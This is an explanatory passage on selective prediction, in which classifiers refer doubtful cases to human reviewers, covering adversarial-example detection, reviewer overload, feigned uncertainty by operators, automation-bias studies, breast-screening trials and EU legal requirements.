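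Testing the classifier on newly labelled cases shows whether it is still accurate, whatever has changed. *ShiftGuard* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy can differ even on a new test set collected in nominally the same way as the original, so an operator should not wait for an obvious change before checking. If the platform's selective risk has risen from 3.75% to 6%, a check with a 5% false-alarm rate needs roughly 500 accepted posts to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

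The platform can then use the new labels to reset its threshold, which works if errors still tend to have low confidence. If the classifier misclassifies coded threats with a confidence of 0.98, the platform would have to refer nearly every post to catch them, and retraining the classifier on labelled examples would work better. After a rule change, the platform can reuse its old held-out posts if it relabels them under the new rule.

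### Detecting inputs designed to cause errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier err. A system that could detect these inputs could refer them to a human reviewer instead of classifying them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting them is not much easier than classifying them correctly if computing time is unlimited.

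Suppose a detector protects an input against alterations up to size ε. This means that it labels the original correctly, and either refers or correctly labels every version within distance ε. One can then build a classifier that never refers and is right on every version within ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered input and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it refers the input, search within a distance of ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that input's label.

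The search always succeeds because the original is within ε/2 of the altered input and the detector accepts it. Any other input that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is also right. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier that resists alterations up to ε/2 can be used to build a detector that resists alterations up to ε.

The theorem helps in judging claims about new detectors. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifiers that sorted small photographs into ten classes resisted changes to each pixel of up to 4/255 of the brightness range on about 79% of images. If a detector protects 90% of images against changes of 8/255, a classifier must exist that resists changes of 4/255 on 90% of images, which would be a breakthrough. The claimed performance of 12 out of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later tests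 completely broke many such detectors.

The search in the second step may take too long to run, so the theorem does not prove that practical detection is impossible. Tramèr's scepticism relies on evidence that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, limits robustness. The theorem also has weaker implications for systems that refer many ordinary cases, because it counts each referral of an unaltered input as a failure. If a platform refers 20% of ordinary posts and misclassifies another 3%, the theorem guarantees a classifier that is robust on at most 77% of posts.

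### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

Attackers can make large alterations to an input. Goldwasser and colleagues cite spammers who covered parts of explicit images with large coloured rectangles. An attacker who finds an input that the system confidently misclassifies can also send it thousands of times. A system that judges each input separately by a fixed rule will accept every copy, so the researchers designed their system to examine a whole batch of new, unlabelled inputs before deciding which to refer.

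The Rejectron algorithm starts with a classifier that fits the training data perfectly. It then looks for another classifier of the same type that also fits the training data but disagrees with the first on many of the new inputs. It refers the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until the remaining disagreement is small. The true labelling rule is one of the classifiers the search could find, so the search would continue if the first classifier were still making many errors on the inputs that had not been referred.

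With n labelled training cases and n new cases, the guarantee is

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d measures how flexible this type of classifier is, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, wrong automatic decisions make up at most a share ε of the new cases, even if an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier chose them all. The system would also refer at most a share ε of an equally large set of ordinary cases. With d = 10 and δ = 0.01, ε is about 6% for 100,000 cases and 47% for 1,000. Large neural networks are so flexible that the formula typically gives no useful limit.

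The proof also assumes that the labelling rule has not changed and that some classifier of the chosen type matches it exactly. If the best classifier is wrong on 2% of both old and new cases, no method can guarantee that errors on new cases and referrals of old cases both stay below 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues added thousands of near-copies of a few misclassified letters to a test set. They report an error rate of 76.8% for SelectiveNet. Half of the test set was ordinary letters, so this rate is too high for the whole set and may cover only the near-copies. A simpler version of their method trains a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from training inputs and refers those classified as new. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and referred few ordinary letters.

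The guarantee does not limit how many of the new cases the system refers to human reviewers. If an attacker sends half of all inputs, the system may have to refer that entire half.

### Overloading the reviewers

An attacker may want a system to refer as many cases as possible. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Lorenz and colleagues on "availability attacks", in which outsiders tamper with the training data so that many inputs trigger referral. Sending many borderline posts can have a similar effect.

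Suppose a platform's reviewers can decide 2,000 posts a day and normally receive 1,800. An attacker adds 700 doubtful posts a day, so a backlog grows by 500 a day. After ten days, 5,000 posts are waiting and a new referral takes two and a half days to reach a reviewer. If the attack then stops, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by 200 posts a day, so clearing it takes 25 days.

The platform could prevent a backlog by reviewing only the 2,000 most doubtful posts each day. But if the attacker's posts are among these, they displace 500 ordinary posts, which get an automatic decision instead of human review. If the classifier is wrong on 15% of those, the platform makes 75 more errors a day.

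A threshold that depends on queue length, like the one Saketos and colleagues derived, has a similar weakness. A longer queue narrows the review region, and in the earlier example a threat with a probability of 0.20 stays online without review once 19 posts are waiting.

Reviewers would have less work if the platform grouped near-identical posts and reviewed each group once, or if it limited the number of reviews that posts from new accounts can use. The platform also has to decide whether to hide posts while they wait for review. Leaving them online keeps real threats visible for longer, while hiding them delays posts from legitimate authors.

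### Feigned uncertainty

The operator can also misuse referral. Rabanser and colleagues describe a lender that wants to avoid a group of applicants without openly rejecting them. It makes its model appear uncertain about them, sends their applications to a slow and demanding review, and waits for them to give up. Regulators see few rejections, and an accuracy check doesn't reveal the manipulation because the model still predicts the right outcome.

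The researchers showed that a lender could do this by retraining its model to be less confident about a chosen group. In their test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of applicants. The retraining aimed to give the correct outcome a probability of about 0.60, so a lender that required at least 0.70 would refer most of the group. Accuracy on the group was 93.6% before retraining and 93.7% afterwards.

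The proposed check tests for bad calibration, such as a model assigning 60% confidence to predictions that are right 94% of the time. An auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes and measures the calibration error in each confidence bin. In the loan test, the overall calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, and the gap in the targeted bin was 0.11.

Lenders may refuse to disclose their models, and a dishonest lender could invent scores for the audit. The check therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the underlying information. The lender first commits to a model, which it cannot later change without being detected. It then proves that the scores for the reference cases come from this model and that the gap in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. Checking a thousand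 loan cases would take about seven minutes, but checking a thousand face photographs would take nearly four days and require the parties to exchange more than a terabyte of data.

One of the detection results seems to overstate how easy the manipulation is to detect. In a test on photographs, the manipulation targeted images of willow trees, which made up 1% of the total. Changing the confidence of 1% of cases can raise the expected calibration error by at most 0.02, yet the error rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Unless the test contained more willows than stated, the retraining must have changed the scores of many other images too. A manipulation that changed only the targeted images' scores would be harder to detect.

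The check also needs enough reference cases from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. A failed check is only a reason to investigate, because models that nobody has manipulated can also be badly calibrated. A lender can also pass the check by collecting so little data about a group that the model's uncertainty is real. Applicants from that group would face the same slow review, and a deadline for deciding referred applications would protect them better than a calibration test.

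## How well people decide the cases they are sent

Referral lowers a platform's error rate only if its reviewers make fewer mistakes on the referred posts than the classifier would have. In experiments, people have been much less accurate on referred cases than they are in general, and the information the system shows them changes their answers.

### System error and its break-even point

System error is the error rate over all inputs after reviewers have decided the referred cases. In the running example, the classifier leaves 300 errors among the 8,000 posts it decides by itself. If reviewers err on 10% of the other 2,000, they add 200 errors, for a total of 500 in 10,000. In general,

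system error = coverage × selective risk + share referred × reviewers' error rate

which here is 0.8 × 0.0375 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.05.

| Reviewers' error rate on referred posts | Errors by reviewers | All errors | System error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 | 3% |
| 10% | 200 | 500 | 5% |
| 25% | 500 | 800 | 8% |
| 30% | 600 | 900 | 9% |

If reviewers misjudge 25% of the referred posts, the platform makes the same 800 errors it would have made without any review. This break-even point equals the review yield, which is the classifier's own error rate on the referred posts. A system with a low yield therefore needs very accurate reviewers. Smits' decision tree for mammography had a yield of about 7%, so a radiologist who misjudged a larger share of the flagged cases would have done worse than the tree.

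A review is also worth less when reviewers make mistakes. The break-even formula in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* assumes that reviewers never err. Under that assumption, a review in the earlier example, where each error costs 15, is worth up to 3.75. If reviewers err on 10% of posts, they prevent a net 300 errors instead of 500, and a review is worth up to 2.25.

Sending reviewers more posts may not help either. The classifier is wrong on 3.75% of the posts it keeps, so having reviewers check all of those too would improve the result only if they erred on fewer than 3.75% of them.

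### Why referred cases are harder

Suppose the platform tests its reviewers on a random sample of posts and they are right 97% of the time. They could still be wrong on 10% of the posts referred to them, because most of the sample consists of posts they would never receive. For example, if they err on 1.25% of the 8,000 posts that are easy for the classifier and 10% of the 2,000 that are hard, they make 300 errors in 10,000.

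Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) directly measured people's accuracy on referred cases in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Their system detects animals in photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti and refers about 1% of the photographs to people, which would leave a conservation team with roughly 1,000 a month to check instead of 109,000. The volunteers who had labelled the original collection were individually right on 96.1% of photographs. When 198 people recruited online, who were told nothing about the model, judged 80 of the referred photographs, they were right on 58.4%. Guessing would have given 50%.

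The drop is not entirely due to difficulty, since the online participants had much less practice than the volunteers. The researchers also chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, although it was right on 57.7% of all those it referred. When participants did not see the model's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. If the 80 photographs had included the same share of correct classifications as all those referred, the participants' accuracy would have been about 60%, only slightly better than the model's.

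People and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. A distant animal on the horizon is hard to see for both.

### The model's label and the fact of referral

Bondi and colleagues also varied what participants saw beside each photograph: the model's answer, a note that the model had deferred, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants were right. The figures for photographs with the model's answer are calculated from the study's reported averages.

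| | Participants knew of the referral | Participants did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer hidden | 61.9% | 58.4% |
| Model's answer shown | about 59% | about 56.5% |

Participants did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its answer. Bondi and colleagues suggest that knowing about the deferral made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people took.

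Seeing only the model's answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. Without seeing the answer, people already agreed with it in most of the cases where it was right, so there was less room for improvement. If these effects stayed the same, showing the answer would raise overall accuracy whenever the model was right on more than 63% of the referred cases, because 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7) = 0.63. The platform's classifier is right on 75% of the posts it refers, so hiding its label might not be better there.

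The experiment may also have encouraged too much trust in the model, which was right on nine out of ten photographs in the practice round but only half in the test. Two experts on the collection who took the same test also did better when they knew of the referral, though the combination of messages affected them differently.

### Automation bias and the effect of silence

People show automation bias when they rely too heavily on a machine's output and accept its mistakes. Withholding doubtful predictions should prevent this, and simulations usually assume that reviewers then decide as they would without a machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

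The clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. For each condition, they decided whether to give the standard treatment. They judged three patients alone and then six with a model's help. For three of those six, the system identified at least one of the model's predictions as potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the predictions or a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones. The table covers only decisions where the system identified the prediction as potentially harmful.

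| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When predictions were withheld, clinicians no longer gave more unneeded treatments than they did without the model, but they still left out more needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient did not have pneumonia, although all of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Another possible reason for the omissions is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions.

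The difference in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in omitted treatments was. Every clinician judged the three unaided cases first, so tiredness or loss of interest could explain part of the change. The withholding rule also used the known diagnoses to find the model's mistakes, although about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real system would not have those diagnoses, so it would show clinicians many more wrong predictions.

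Experience with such tools may reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had never used one, the share of needed treatments left out was 13 percentage points higher when the model deferred than when they worked alone, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

A platform that asks only one question about each post can avoid part of this difficulty, because there are no other predictions on the screen. If it instead checks each post separately for threats, hate and sexual content, it faces the same choice as the hospital. Its reviewers may overlook the category for which the classifier made no prediction.

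### Offering a set of possible labels

A system can show reviewers a conformal set of plausible labels instead of one label or none. With sixteen classes, this can narrow a hard question to two or three answers. It doesn't help when there are only two classes, because a set with both labels excludes nothing.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested prediction sets on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgments about photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. Participants were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. In a strict version of the test, participants had to choose a label from the set. In a lenient version, they could also choose "other" and give a different label.

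The strict version gave higher accuracy at every level of containment worth considering. This is surprising, because a person who has to choose from a set without the true label is certain to be wrong. If 5% of sets miss the true label, 50 of 1,000 answers will be wrong, and people have to be right on 80% of the remaining 950 to match their unaided accuracy of 76%. The result suggests that participants who were allowed to choose a label outside the set often did so when the set contained the right answer.

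Average accuracy does not show how often the system misleads people. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count a case as harm if someone would have been right alone but is wrong when they must choose from the system's prediction set. They use conformal risk control to limit how often this happens, and find that a stricter limit can reduce accuracy. A hospital may accept this reduction, since a doctor who recognised a disease but could not select it would have good reason to object.

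The size of a set also shows the reviewer how doubtful the case is. In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same containment guarantee. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a set is not well defined. For example, a set of two labels does not show which one is more likely.

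These experiments used sets for every case, while a referral system would use them only for the hardest cases. The experiments also relied mostly on photographs that untrained people can judge.

### Long shifts and rare positives

In the experiments by Bondi and by Jabbour, most participants finished in under half an hour. About half of the wildlife photographs contained an animal, and respiratory patients often have at least one of the three diseases. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a moderator decides cases in the seventh hour of a shift, or how well a radiologist does when finding cancer in about six of every 1,000 women.

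Psychologists have found that people overlook rare targets more often than common ones. Fatigue can make this worse, and so can long queues, which leave reviewers less time for each case. An operator can measure both effects by mixing cases with known answers into the normal queue and comparing error rates at different hours. These test cases should include enough positives to estimate how often reviewers miss them, but not so many that positives stop being rare.

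Referral can make positives less rare among the cases people review, because a system that clears the obviously harmless cases leaves reviewers with a higher share of harmful ones. The size of this increase is known for breast screening, which is discussed below.

### Differences between reviewers

A team's average error rate can hide one reviewer who makes more errors than the classifier would. Suppose four people review 500 posts each, with error rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 28%. Together they make 200 errors, an average of 10%. The fourth reviewer makes 140 of those errors, while the classifier would have made 125 on the same 500 posts. The platform would have fewer errors if it left those posts to the classifier, and far fewer if the other three reviewed them.

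In many face-matching systems, software proposes that two photographs show the same person and a human reviewer confirms or rejects the match. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study that gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of face recognition and compared their judgments with those of six algorithms. People's abilities varied widely, which suggests that reviewers' abilities can too. The algorithms agreed most with the people who scored highest, and David Dobolyi, who led the study, says that an average person may be no better than a particular model.

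The reported results measure people's agreement with the algorithms, not how many of the algorithms' mistakes they caught. High scorers may agree with an algorithm because both are usually right. To find out who is useful as a reviewer, an operator has to test people on pairs that the algorithm gets wrong. Agreement with some algorithms also differed between Black and white faces, so the test should include both.

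Even a short test can identify a very weak reviewer. On 50 referred posts with reliable labels, the reviewer who errs on 28% would make about 14 mistakes and the one who errs on 4% would make about 2. Distinguishing a 4% error rate from a 6% one would take thousands of posts, but that difference matters much less.

### Breast screening

Researchers have studied referral in breast screening, first in simulations and later in routine use. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated using software to make the clearest decisions for one of the two radiologists. The software classifies scans with a very low cancer score as normal and issues a warning for those with a very high score. The radiologist decides the rest without seeing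 the software's output.

They tested this on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly classified as normal. The last column gives the share of examinations that the software correctly classified as normal without a radiologist.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cleared by software |
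|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, more automatic | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, more cautious | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The software was worse than a radiologist across all the scans, but better on those where its score was most extreme. Among 10,000 women, about 62 of whom have a cancer that screening can find, one reader using the main setting would detect one or two more cancers and avoid about 100 false alarms. These figures exclude cancers that both original readers missed, so the true sensitivity of every method is lower.

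The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every automatic decision and read the remaining scans as they had before. Dvijotham and colleagues' evaluation of CoDoC relied on similar old records. Actual practice can be very different. The later study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, with a newer version of the software in routine use. Radiologists still read every scan. The software tagged some scans as normal and warned radiologists if they had called a highly suspicious scan normal.

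Among the 260,739 women whose radiologists used the software, 2,233 examinations led to such a warning. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected more than half, so they did not follow the software blindly, but the simulation had counted those warnings as accepted. The second reader might have found some of the 204 cancers anyway.

With the software, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. These figures are statistically adjusted because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software and tended to use it for easier ones. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The difference is much larger after the adjustment, so the result depends on how well the adjustment accounts for the radiologists' choices.

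The same data show how sorting concentrates detected cancers in the scans without a "normal" tag. Across the whole software group, about 6.4 of every 1,000 women had a detected cancer. The rate was 15.7 per 1,000 among scans without the tag and 0.13 per 1,000 among scans with it. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. This saves time, but radiologists who trust the tag may also look less carefully. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal, and any they missed would appear only later.

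The Swedish MASAI trial was designed to count interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with software, which gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how, in the software group, one radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. This differs from abstention because the software decided no case by itself, and the second reader was assigned to the scans with the highest risk rather than those on which the software was least certain.

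*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, the trial's final report in *The Lancet* in 2026, gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is enough to conclude that AI support was not more than 20% worse, as the trial aimed to show, but not that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

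The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening round may have found the remaining cancers anyway, and finding them sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Some might never have caused symptoms. The organisation considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks on the images.

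Sorting by risk can leave cases that need a second reader with only one, a problem similar to incomplete error capture. In the retrospective comparison of software versions, the version used in the MASAI trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. Under the trial's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had just one reader. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, but the share for interval cancers was almost unchanged.

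A system presented at a radiology conference is closer to abstention. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes its three zones: one where a positive prediction is reliable, one where a negative prediction is reliable, and an uncertain one where radiologists should rely on their own judgment. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this guidance, 73.3% with ordinary software and 61.7% without help, although the article's summary gives 93% for the new system. Specificity did not differ significantly.

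These figures cannot apply to ordinary screening, because the test must have contained a much larger share of cancers. Without help, only 66.4% of negative readings were correct. In a screening programme, more than 99% of women do not have cancer, so a reader who called every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says the system needs larger studies with readers and tests in varied screening populations.

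### When qualified reviewers disagree

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose two people independently review each of the platform's 2,000 referred posts, and each errs on 10%. They agree on the wrong answer for 20 posts and disagree on 360. If a third person with the same error rate settles the disagreements, 36 of those decisions will be wrong. That leaves 56 wrong decisions instead of 200, and system error falls from 5% to about 3.6%. This takes 4,360 reviews instead of 2,000.

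The calculation overstates the benefit of extra reviewers if the same posts mislead everyone. Suppose 100 of each reviewer's 200 errors are on such posts and the rest are independent. A second and third reviewer would then reduce the errors only to about 115. Reviewers with different information or training are more useful than several who make the same mistakes.

In German breast screening, if either radiologist finds a scan suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. In Eisemann and colleagues' data, 11.8% of examinations went to a conference, which cleared about 64% of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which software could also send an examination to a conference if its risk score was high enough, even when neither radiologist had selected it. The radiologists did not see the software's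 result while reading, so it could not influence their own judgments.

Adding reviewers does little to make decisions more consistent when the rule is unclear. In the earlier example, three of five reviewers thought that a friendly "I'll kill you" broke a rule against violent language directed at other users, and two did not. If reviewers in general split this way, two identical posts judged by different people will get different decisions 48% of the time. Having panels of three vote on each post would triple the platform's review costs and lower that figure only to 46%.

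It therefore helps to have reviewers record the fact and the part of the rule they relied on. If one of them overlooked a sentence in the post, rereading it settles the disagreement. If they made different guesses about who the author was addressing, the platform should retrieve the conversation. If they agree on the facts but read the rule differently, the people responsible for the rule should decide which reading applies, write it down and give reviewers an example.

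Until they do, the platform should count these posts separately from reviewer errors, so that it doesn't treat a defensible reading of the rule as a mistake.

### Testing the classifier and reviewers together

Most benchmarks score a model alone, which may not show how much human work it will need. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole system, including human review. An operator sets how reliable the combined decisions must be. READY then uses one set of cases to find the review policy that meets this target with the least human work, and tests that policy, unchanged, on separate cases. If no policy meets the target, the system does not qualify.

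They applied this to 16 AI agents, which are language models that use tools to complete tasks, and 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent has to find the relevant blood tests, apply the clinical definition, and give an answer and its confidence in that answer. The review policy determines which answers go to a clinician.

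GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases by itself and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases, about a third more than the 29.6% Sonnet 5 needed. A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would have picked the agent that needs more review.

These shares are surprisingly high. If reviewers were always right, sending them a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise accuracy to about 83%, well above the 76% target. Part of the difference could be the margin needed to show statistically, from a limited number of cases, that accuracy meets the target. Reviewer mistakes, or a definition of success that requires more than a right answer, would also increase the amount of review. A hospital would have to replace the assumptions about reviewers with measurements of its own clinicians before relying on such a profile.

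### Legal duties

European law also sets requirements for human review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override their output. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract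 makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A lender that refers only its doubtful applications must therefore also offer a review to applicants whom its model confidently rejects.
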